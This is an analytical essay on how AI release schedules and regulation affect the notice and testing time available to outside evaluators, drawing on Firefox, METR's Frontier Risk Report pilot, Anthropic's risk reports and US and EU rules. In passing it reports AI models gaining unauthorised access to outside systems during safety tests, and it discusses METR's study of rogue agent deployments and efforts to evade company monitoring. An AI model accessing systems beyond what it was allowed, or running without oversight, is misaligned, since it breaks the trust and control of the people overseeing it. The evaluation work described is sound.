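*On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues) examined 312,502 Firefox test runs from 2006 to 2012, most of them done by hand. Testers used almost 1,100 different test cases on Firefox 4, the last version before Mozilla switched to rapid releases, then 270 on Firefox 5 and about 100 on Firefox 12. But the median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127, so they were checking fewer things more intensively. A Mozilla test engineer considered the narrower scope a strength because the team could concentrate on the areas most likely to fail.

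Volunteer testing declined after the switch to six-week releases. The yearly versions had 6,010 different testers and the six-week versions had 105, but these totals exaggerate the fall because the first covers about five years and the second only one. The median number of testers per day fell much less, from 1.7 to 1.0. Other Mozilla projects were also competing for volunteers. Even so, the engineer confirmed that it had become harder to build a large testing community and said that Mozilla often didn't hear about problems until after release. Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contract testers to keep up.

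Frequent AI launches seem to favour evaluators who have staff and software ready over people who test in their spare time. A developer that relies on volunteers to find unusual problems may have to pay for some of that work or hear about the problems later.

The even timetable also helped Mozilla's own staff. *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post written from inside the project, reports that security reviews came earlier and more steadily, without sudden demands for twenty in a month. Developers also felt less pressure to squeeze in an unfinished feature, since the next release was only six weeks away. An AI developer could benefit similarly if it could hold back a risky feature until the next model without losing much.

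Reports still have to reach someone with time to act on them. According to *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Firefox had about 2,600 bug reports in August 2011 that nobody had touched since Firefox 4 came out five months earlier. The six-week release cycle, which some people blamed, had been running for only about two of those months.

None of this separates the effect of regularity from the effect of pace, because Mozilla changed both at once. It might have kept the volunteers with yearly releases on a fixed date, or lost even more of them with irregular releases every few weeks.

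### Security and the honeymoon

A faster release schedule gives developers less time to check new code, which could make a browser less secure. *Moving Targets*, by Clark, Collis and colleagues, tested this by comparing Firefox's six-week versions with its Extended Support Release, which Mozilla kept for about a year and changed mainly to fix security flaws. Each six-week version added an average of 290,000 lines of code and removed 160,000, changing about a tenth of the program.

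People didn't report security flaws at a substantially higher rate. Most of the flaws were in older code. When one of the six-week versions did introduce a flaw, people almost always found it after Mozilla had replaced that version.

Clark and colleagues think attackers need time to learn unfamiliar code, and so have to keep learning if Mozilla keeps changing it. In 2010, Clark and other researchers had described a "honeymoon", a delay between the release of new software and the discovery of its first flaw.

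The same delay affects people who look for flaws to report them. A low number of reports may mean the new code is safe, or that nobody has studied it long enough. Few reports in the first month after launch are therefore weak evidence that an AI model is safe. If a new version arrives every two months, outsiders may never get to know any version well.

The honeymoon period between release and the first discovered flaw could also be much shorter for a model than for a browser. Attackers usually need to understand how a program works before they can exploit it, but anyone can try an existing jailbreak on a new model on launch day. The model's behavior in long or unusual tasks is unfamiliar, takes longer to explore, and may matter more for safety.

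### Why old results don't carry over to a new model

Firefox's testers could narrow their work because they knew which parts of the browser had changed. If nobody had touched the code behind the "back" button, last month's test result was probably still valid. But further training can change a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't mean to alter, and evaluators have no list of changed lines to help them decide what to retest. For example, UK AISI found a sharp fall in refusals between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

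An evaluator who copied Mozilla's approach and tested only the advertised improvements could easily miss a change like this. Repeating a broad set of automated tests on every version would be safer. These tests are easy to rerun, but somebody has to investigate surprising results, and volunteers have little time for that when another launch is a few weeks away.

Mozilla's Extended Support Release may be the most useful idea for academics. Mozilla created it for companies that needed to approve one version of Firefox and keep it for longer than six weeks. An AI developer could likewise choose one model a year and promise to keep a fixed version available for three years, while launching other models as often as it liked. Academics who needed a stable subject could study that model from the start. The developer might still have to update the safeguards around it, so researchers would need either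 a record of those changes or access to the model without the safeguards.

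## Risk assessments held at fixed intervals instead of at each launch

Evaluators could also assess each company on dates they choose themselves instead of at each launch. The main argument for this is that a model can do serious harm before it has a launch date.

### Harm before launch

Checking a product just before it goes on sale makes sense when the main danger is to its users, as in METR's examples of crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys. In January 2025, METR argued that powerful AI was more like dangerous pathogens or nuclear technology, which need strict security long before deployment. A developer can withdraw a model from the public or from its own staff, but training is harder to reverse because thieves could steal the finished model even if nobody was using it. METR recommended that developers test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest,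 and try to forecast a model's abilities before building it.

Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn went further in 2026, writing on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Axios reported his comment a week after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test.

Something similar had already happened at Anthropic in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model online. Anthropic didn't launch Opus 4.6 until 5 February, which supports Hobbhahn's point about timing. But the test itself caused the harm, so testing earlier would also bring that danger forward unless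 evaluators isolate the model properly.

Evaluators who test models only before launch would never examine a model that its developer doesn't release. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

If companies were assessed at fixed intervals, evaluators would know in advance when their busy periods were, even if every launch came as a surprise. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google launch a flagship model about every 25 days, or 14 or 15 a year. Two assessments a year would replace those irregular dates with two known ones, though each would involve much more work than testing one model.

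### METR's pilot

Evaluating GPT-5 in 2025 encouraged METR to try assessing the whole industry. That autumn, METR set out a plan to examine the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results in a public report. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The pilot covered "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run without human knowledge or permission.

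METR negotiated agreements for the pilot, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy. The assessment window then ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing.

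According to its progress report, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended tasks, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The report also used findings from a separate project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish, and could remove or anonymise details, but they had no right to block the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publishing the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

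The public report is more than 300 pages long, and METR thanked staff at all four companies for substantial work on the process. In autumn 2025, METR said that each of its three main areas, including risk assessment, could use about $5 million in 2026. If METR spent all $5 million for risk assessment on two rounds with four companies, each round would cost $625,000 per company, not including the companies' own staff time.

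Assessing all four companies in the same month also creates a busy season like the one auditors have. METR could spread the work by assessing one company every six or seven weeks. The public report would no longer describe the industry at a single point in time, but METR already tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

METR still depended on developers during the pilot. Any company could withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the release of its information. Partly to protect its working relationships, METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. Repeating the assessment on a known timetable could reduce this dependence. If a second report covered only three of the four companies in the first, outsiders would notice, and the fourth would have to explain its absence.

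### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model. This commitment is separate from any legal reporting duties. Each report describes the company's situation as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers all public models, plus internal ones that Anthropic believes pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

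The 2026 reports came out in February and August. Because both covered the same kinds of danger, readers could see that Anthropic had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Such comparisons are harder between system cards that use different tests for different models.

Anthropic had already tried a fixed interval in its first policy, from 2023, which required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, the company admitted that its latest round had finished three days late, and said the delay had allowed better work. It extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The three-month deadline had put pressure on the testers even though no launch depended on it.

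METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. The first two reports in the table came before the regular series. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed Anthropic's models as of summer 2025, and the next report covered only Opus 4.6.

| Anthropic's report | Report date | METR's review published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 28 Oct 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 0 |
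| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | 11 Feb 2026 | 12 Mar 2026 | 29 |
| February risk report, automated research | Feb 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 69 |
| August risk report, misalignment | 14 Aug 2026 | 20 Oct 2026 | 67 |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 Aug 2026 | 5 Nov 2026 | 83 |

The last column shows how late each review appeared, which can differ from how long METR worked on it. For the pilot, METR must have had the report before the public did. METR received a revised version of the Opus 4.6 report on 3 March, during its review (METR, 2026).

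The best-documented review is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report. METR started on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. One version assessed the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The work took 52 days, and publication followed 11 days later.

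Anthropic's current policy asks outside reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. None of the three reviews in the regular series appeared within 30 days of Anthropic's own publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the August misalignment section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report, but it still took 67 days to appear.

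Taking longer let METR use evidence that nobody had when deciding in February whether to release Opus 4.6. For its claim that the model couldn't automate research, Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most reassuring answer they could give to the main question was a chance below 50%, and Anthropic counted as a "no" one person who never directly answered. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone. It agreed because, by May, it also had its own test results and there were no public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field of research.

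By the time METR published the review, Opus 4.6 had been public for 92 days and Anthropic had launched Opus 4.7. The review also didn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

The reviews of the August report were even further behind. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after the report's coverage date of 15 July. Anthropic launched Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 between those dates. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

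On the same day, METR published a much more current assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. METR did this assessment itself, so it didn't have to wait for Anthropic to write a report. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore had to take more of METR's conclusion on trust.

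### Models that arrive between assessments

A model can enter internal use just after one assessment and be superseded before the next. Suppose a company's best internal model changes every 65 days, close to the average gap between flagship launches at OpenAI and Anthropic, and METR holds a four-week assessment every 182 days. About half of those models would be introduced and superseded between assessments.

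The public would also wait a long time for results on a new model. If a model enters internal use on a random day, the next assessment starts an average of 91 days later. Adding the pilot's 28-day window and 64 days to publication brings the average wait to 183 days. The table shows how this wait changes with more frequent assessments or faster publication.

| Time from end of window to publication | Assessment every 182 days | Assessment every 91 days |
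|---|---|---|
| 64 days | 183 days | About 138 days |
| 32 days | 151 days | About 106 days |

Holding assessments twice as often saves about 45 days, while halving the 64 days to publication saves 32. Publishing faster probably takes much less work, since it doesn't require another round of testing. Companies spent some of the 64 days deciding what METR could disclose, and they could agree on more of this with METR in advance.

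OpenAI and Anthropic launched seven flagships, from Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-6 Astra, between the end of the pilot's window and the end of September 2026. METR tentatively planned to repeat the process in late 2026.

The pilot's findings still have some use for the seven models, because METR also looked at monitoring and working practices, which may change more slowly than a company's models. But METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months", so even by its own account its reassurance would not hold for long.

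Anthropic deals with the gap by adding updates between its regular reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it must publish an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than the models it has analysed. This arrangement is sensible, but the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination. An outside evaluator with continuous access could check whether the company had taken too long to decide.

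### Preparing for a known date

A company that knows when evaluators are coming can prepare for them. It might assign extra staff to monitor its agents for a month, or wait until the assessment ends before giving employees a risky new model. METR asked for the most capable internal model "at the time of assessment", which leaves the company some control over which model evaluators assess.

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear examined when to announce a test in advance, using speeding as an example. If there are few police and fines are low, many drivers will risk speeding when patrols are hidden. Announcing where the police are will at least slow drivers on those roads. If there are many police or fines are high, keeping the locations secret works better because drivers have to slow down everywhere.

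The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose careful monitoring costs an AI company $1 million a week, and an evaluator examines four weeks out of every 26. The company monitors only when monitoring costs less than the expected penalty for being caught not doing it.

| Penalty for each week caught | Known dates | Secret, random weeks |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 4 weeks of monitoring | None |
| $10 million | 4 weeks | All 26 weeks |

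If the dates are secret, the company has a 15% chance of being examined in any given week. A $3 million penalty then has an expected cost of about $460,000 a week, so the company doesn't monitor. A $10 million penalty has an expected cost of about $1.5 million a week, so the company monitors all the time. It starts monitoring when the penalty reaches $6.5 million.

In METR's pilot, a company could leave quietly or remove details, so the penalty for a bad result was probably low. By Lazear's reasoning, a low penalty favours known dates, although companies also have their own reasons to monitor their agents. If regulators or customers started to punish bad results heavily, secret dates would become more attractive.

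Keeping inspection dates secret doesn't stop people from changing their behaviour once the inspectors arrive. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Medicare admissions to almost 2,000 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing the week of an unannounced inspection with the three weeks before and after. Of the patients admitted during inspection weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death for every 830 admissions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.01 to 0.22 points, so the effect could be very small.

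The difference was larger at major teaching hospitals, where mortality was 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% in the surrounding weeks. Mortality rose again after the inspectors left. Staff probably took more care while inspectors were present, though the study couldn't show exactly what they did differently.

An AI company's employees could review agents' work more carefully during an assessment, with or without warning. They would find it harder to change a model's capabilities for a month and then restore them. A known date should therefore distort findings about capabilities less than findings about monitoring and everyday practice.

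Evaluators can reduce the problem by examining records from the whole period since their last visit. In the example above, if they checked logs from all 26 weeks, even a $3 million penalty would make constant monitoring worthwhile. Anthropic's policy already requires each risk report to discuss noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards since the last report, along with some decisions made between reports to use new models internally.

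Records are useful only if someone finds the important parts. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had reached real outside systems, and found three. It discovered the January incident with Opus 4.6 only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. METR's pilot had started within weeks of the incident, but Anthropic couldn't have told METR about it before August.

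Keeping evaluators in the company all the time would avoid a fixed window. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six people and Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic could veto METR's earlier reviews in 2026, though it didn't block the ones that were published.

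A permanent team could examine a new internal model without waiting for a launch or the next assessment. But placing six people at each of the pilot's four companies would require 24 evaluators, many with skills that are hard to find. METR may be able to afford this, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become less willing to criticise them, so rotating the team could be worth the extra training.

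### Why launch tests are still needed

METR said that testing before launch could prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and it never argued that developers should stop. A launch can give millions of people access to a model, including some who want to misuse it. METR has also continued to publish evaluations tied to launches, including one of GPT-5.6 Sol 38 days after the Frontier Risk Report and one of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

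Evaluators often can't test a model's safeguards until they have the version the public will use. UK AISI could not have used a company-wide assessment completed in March to determine whether OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards worked at launch in April.

Launch tests matter even more for open-weight models, because developers can't recall the weights once they're published. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launch, so the next six-monthly assessment would probably have come too late. No Chinese developer, including Moonshot, took part in METR's pilot.

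An evaluator may also have more influence before a launch, because the developer still has a decision to make. A report issued on a fixed schedule might arrive when the developer isn't planning to release, train or withdraw a model, which makes the report easier to ignore. The developer could avoid this by agreeing beforehand to restrict internal use if an assessment reached a particular conclusion.

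But launch tests can miss problems unrelated to a new model. Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping build biological weapons hadn't run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and Anthropic launched several models in that time. An evaluator testing the public version of any of them would have found the filters working normally.

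Evaluators could use regular assessments for slow, company-wide work, then check at each launch what had changed. This would leave more time for testing. In the earlier example, an evaluator with eight days of set-up, a ten-day access window and no notice had only two days to test. If a recent assessment had already settled the legal terms and connected most of the software, set-up might take three days, leaving seven for testing. It would save less time if the new model needed new tests.

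## Government and industry rules on notice and testing time

Developers usually decide how much notice and testing time outside evaluators get. In 2026 the US government started to influence those decisions, first by offering to test models early and then by making direct requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU, California and New York have rules about what developers must report and when, and evaluators have written their own standard.

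### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for early access to "covered frontier models". A model is covered if the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that its hacking ability passes a threshold in a classified test.

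A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. This part of the order does not authorise the government to require a licence or approval before a release.

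Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the terms. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public launch. The law firm King & Spalding summarised the period as up to 30 days before public release. For GPT-5.6, which OpenAI opened to trusted partners on 26 June and to everyone on 9 July, a full 30-day period would have started on 27 May by the order's wording, but on 9 June by King & Spalding's.

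The order doesn't define "trusted partner", so it's unclear whether the 30-day period would shorten testing time for private evaluators such as METR. If METR counts as a trusted partner, a developer that used the full 30 days would have to keep METR waiting until the government had finished. Otherwise, the developer could give METR and the government access on the same day.

The framework also covers only hacking ability. A model that was unusually good at deceiving its users, or at helping someone make a biological weapon, wouldn't qualify unless it was good at hacking too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

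### The 90-day draft

An earlier draft of the order would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before release, three times as long as the final order allows. Gizmodo, which obtained a copy, reported that the 90 days preceded wider release, but the clause quoted by PPC Land counted them back from release to trusted partners, as the final order does. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported 90 days as a minimum, but the quoted wording doesn't support that.

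Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it. He said he disliked some aspects of it and worried that it could hurt American companies competing with China, according to CyberScoop. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had reportedly objected to the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

Ninety days is longer than the average gap between flagship launches at either OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that used the whole period would often have handed over its next model before the government had finished with the last one. The average number of models under review equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the days each one stays. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together launch a flagship about every 25 days, so if every flagship were covered and stayed for the full period:

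- 90-day reviews: 90 ÷ 25 = 3.6 models under review at once
- 30-day reviews: 30 ÷ 25 = 1.2 models

The shorter period gives the government less time with each model, but the government would also need only about a third as many teams. The same staff could therefore spend about as many hours on each model under either plan. Extra days would still help with experiments that must be run one after another, like those Apollo needed for Claude Opus 4.6.

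### A framework that evaluators can't read

A White House official said on 3 August that the agencies had finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics and the start date were also secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House wouldn't disclose who had seen the document.

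In August, the White House previewed the framework for a selected group that included some companies but mostly left out smaller and open-source developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. Gold (2026) first reported their letter in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. The framework was still secret on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

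Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, criticised the agencies for revealing so little, and Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against them in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

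This secrecy limits how much the framework can help outsiders predict releases. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for up to 30 days of government access. A developer that has seen the framework can do that, but UK AISI or a university team can't tell whether a model is in review, how long the review usually takes, or whether a delay is routine. If the government published only how long its reviews took, evaluators could better estimate launch dates without learning anything about the classified tests.

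It isn't clear how many developers take part. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but didn't name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

### CAISI's agreements

US CAISI was already testing unreleased models before the order. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate models before and after public release. The agreements build on earlier partnerships that CAISI and the companies had renegotiated.

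The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased leading models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

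The announcement doesn't mention a notice period or a minimum testing time, but a standing agreement should give CAISI more useful testing days because its staff don't have to renegotiate access and secrecy for each model. In the set-up model from earlier, this is work that an evaluator can finish before receiving the AI model. CAISI had one week with each of the two Claude Opus models for which Anthropic reported the length of testing, so saving even two days would make a noticeable difference.

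Independent researchers get little from these agreements. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic promised the agency access before and after release but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI's findings may lead a developer to fix a problem without anyone else knowing it existed.

The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is still the industry's main contact for testing and still sets up voluntary agreements, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns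 about the centre's independence. Private evaluators depend on developers for access, while CAISSI may now face political pressure when a finding would embarrass the administration or delay a launch it favours.

### How the White House has changed release dates

The Trump administration described its June order as voluntary, and the White House said on social media that it wasn't overseeing AI models. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced an AI model off the market.

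Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received an export-control directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the US or abroad, including its own employees. The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's statement, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

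CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive didn't order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to make sure it complied. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days later.

An academic who had started a month of tests on launch day would have lost the model on day four. Anthropic's practice is to give two months' notice before it retires a model, but it couldn't do so here because it had no warning itself. American researchers also lost access, although the directive wasn't aimed at them. The directive's wording would have covered UK AISI's British staff wherever they worked.

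The government intervened earlier with GPT-5.6. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on 24 June that the administration wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. The request came out of talks with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Stan describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened.

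This delay probably helped some outsiders. METR's evaluation came out on the first day of the preview, so people could read it 13 days before the general release. Researchers without access also learned that the model existed and had those 13 days to adapt their software and plan tests, but they didn't learn the release date until two days beforehand. An independent evaluator who wanted to join the preview would have needed the government's approval as well as OpenAI's.

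In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until US authorities had tested them. According to Kelly, a senior US official defended the request to Politico by saying that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), adds that Anthropic had limited UK AISI's access to Claude Mythos 5.1.

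If the policy did apply to every new model, it did not always shut out UK AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch on 3 September. A rule that US agencies test first can still leave time for the UK if those agencies finish early enough.

The administration has since withdrawn the request, and US developers may again give UK AISI early access, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on a Telegraph report of 11 October. The companies and the White House didn't immediately comment. Developers still choose whether to share a model and for how long. The reversal came 19 days after Anthropic and OpenAI launched the September models, too late for UK AISI to report on them before launch.

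### Testing one after another

Suppose a developer has a near-final model 30 working days before a fixed launch date. US agencies need 20 days with it. The developer then needs two days to arrange access for UK AISI, which needs four days of set-up before it can start testing.

| Arrangement | US access | UK AISI access | UK testing after set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start on the first day | 30 days | 30 days | 26 days |
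| UK AISI starts halfway through the US tests | 20 days | 18 days | 14 days |
| UK AISI starts after the US tests | 20 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| UK AISI starts after US tests that overrun by 5 days | 25 days | 3 days | 0 days |

UK AISI loses 22 of its 26 testing days by going second, even though the US agencies use only two-thirds of the time available. A five-day overrun removes the remaining four. If METR had to wait for UK AISI as well, it would get no access before launch.

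Advance notice recovers only a little of the lost testing time. If UK AISI knew a model was coming, it might finish half of its set-up while it waited. In the third row of the table, that would raise its testing time from four days to six, which would be about enough for an automated comparison with earlier models but probably not for new experiments.

Testing in sequence has some advantages. If the evaluators share a usage cap, each can use the whole allowance while the other waits. The first evaluator might find a faulty setting or a surprising behaviour and, if secrecy rules allow it, tell the second where to look. The US government may also have a legitimate reason to check a model's hacking ability before the developer sends it abroad. That check would often take only a few days, and both governments could then test the model at the same time.

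The developer could also keep the sequence and delay the launch. Giving the US 30 calendar days and then everyone else 20 working days would take about 58 calendar days, which is close to the average gap between Anthropic's flagship launches.

### The EU, the states and AEF-1

The EU sets the clearest expectation about testing time. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. The maximum in the US order, 30 calendar days, contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it is about equal to the EU's usual minimum.

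Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers who sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Signatories are expected to bring in independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified ones. The code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a proper search. Such a call could be one of the few kinds of notice that reach evaluators with no ties to the company.

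The Act separately requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, a threshold based on the computing power used in training. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the Commission may hear about a model months before launch. However, the notice covers the model's existence, not its release date, and the Commission doesn't have to pass it on to evaluators.

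Under the code, a developer gives the Commission a report on the model's risks, including test results, by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. In some cases, the developer may send the full version up to 15 business days later.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to involve any, so a company could comply by reporting that nobody outside had tested the model. The Act also doesn't set a minimum number of days for outside testing.

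The same law requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This resembles the fixed-interval assessments that METR and Anthropic have tried, but the developer does the assessment and the public doesn't see the summaries. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to publication and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

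AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in outside evaluations. Because it is voluntary, it protects an evaluator only if the developer accepts it or the evaluator turns down work that doesn't meet its conditions.

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's safety controls work. Trump called the accord morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino mentions no testing period.

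| Rule | Who gets notice or access | How early | Binding? | Benefit to independent researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | US government | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | No | None directly |
| CAISI agreements | CAISI and other US agencies | Before public release, with no period announced | No law requires them | None directly |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing the computing threshold, or expecting to | Yes | None directly |
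| EU code of practice | Evaluation teams | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | Only on companies that sign | Some, if the developer brings in outsiders |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators working with a developer | Depends on their agreement | No | Better terms for those who have an agreement |
| California's law | The public | By the day of deployment | Yes | Information at launch, but no access before it |
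| New York's law | The public | Similar to California, from 2027 | Yes | Similar to California |
| White House accord | External auditors or evaluators | No period reported | No | Depends on whom companies choose |

None of these rules requires a developer to announce a launch date in advance to the public. The binding rules mainly require developers to give information to regulators and readers, while the rules that offer evaluators time with a model are voluntary. Under California's law, the report a developer publishes at launch might help an academic without a contract decide what to test first, but it would not give them more time to prepare.

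### Delay, leaks and the advantage to large firms

The most common objection to compulsory testing time is that it would slow American developers but not their foreign rivals. Trump gave this reason for postponing the 90-day draft. A review period delays each model, but it doesn't have to reduce the number of models a company releases.

Suppose a developer finishes a model every 65 days, on days 0, 65 and 130. If each model then spends exactly 30 days in review, the launches fall on days 30, 95 and 160. They are still 65 days apart, because the developer works on the next model during the review, so outsiders can still predict them. If the reviews take 10, 30 and 15 days instead, the launches fall on days 10, 95 and 145. The average delay drops from 30 days to about 18, but the gaps between launches become 85 and 50 days, which makes the next launch harder to predict.

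This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a rival that skipped the review could still release each model to customers a month sooner, which is almost half the gap between flagships. The developer's staff could use the model during the review, which protects the company's own research but means the review wouldn't prevent harm from internal use.

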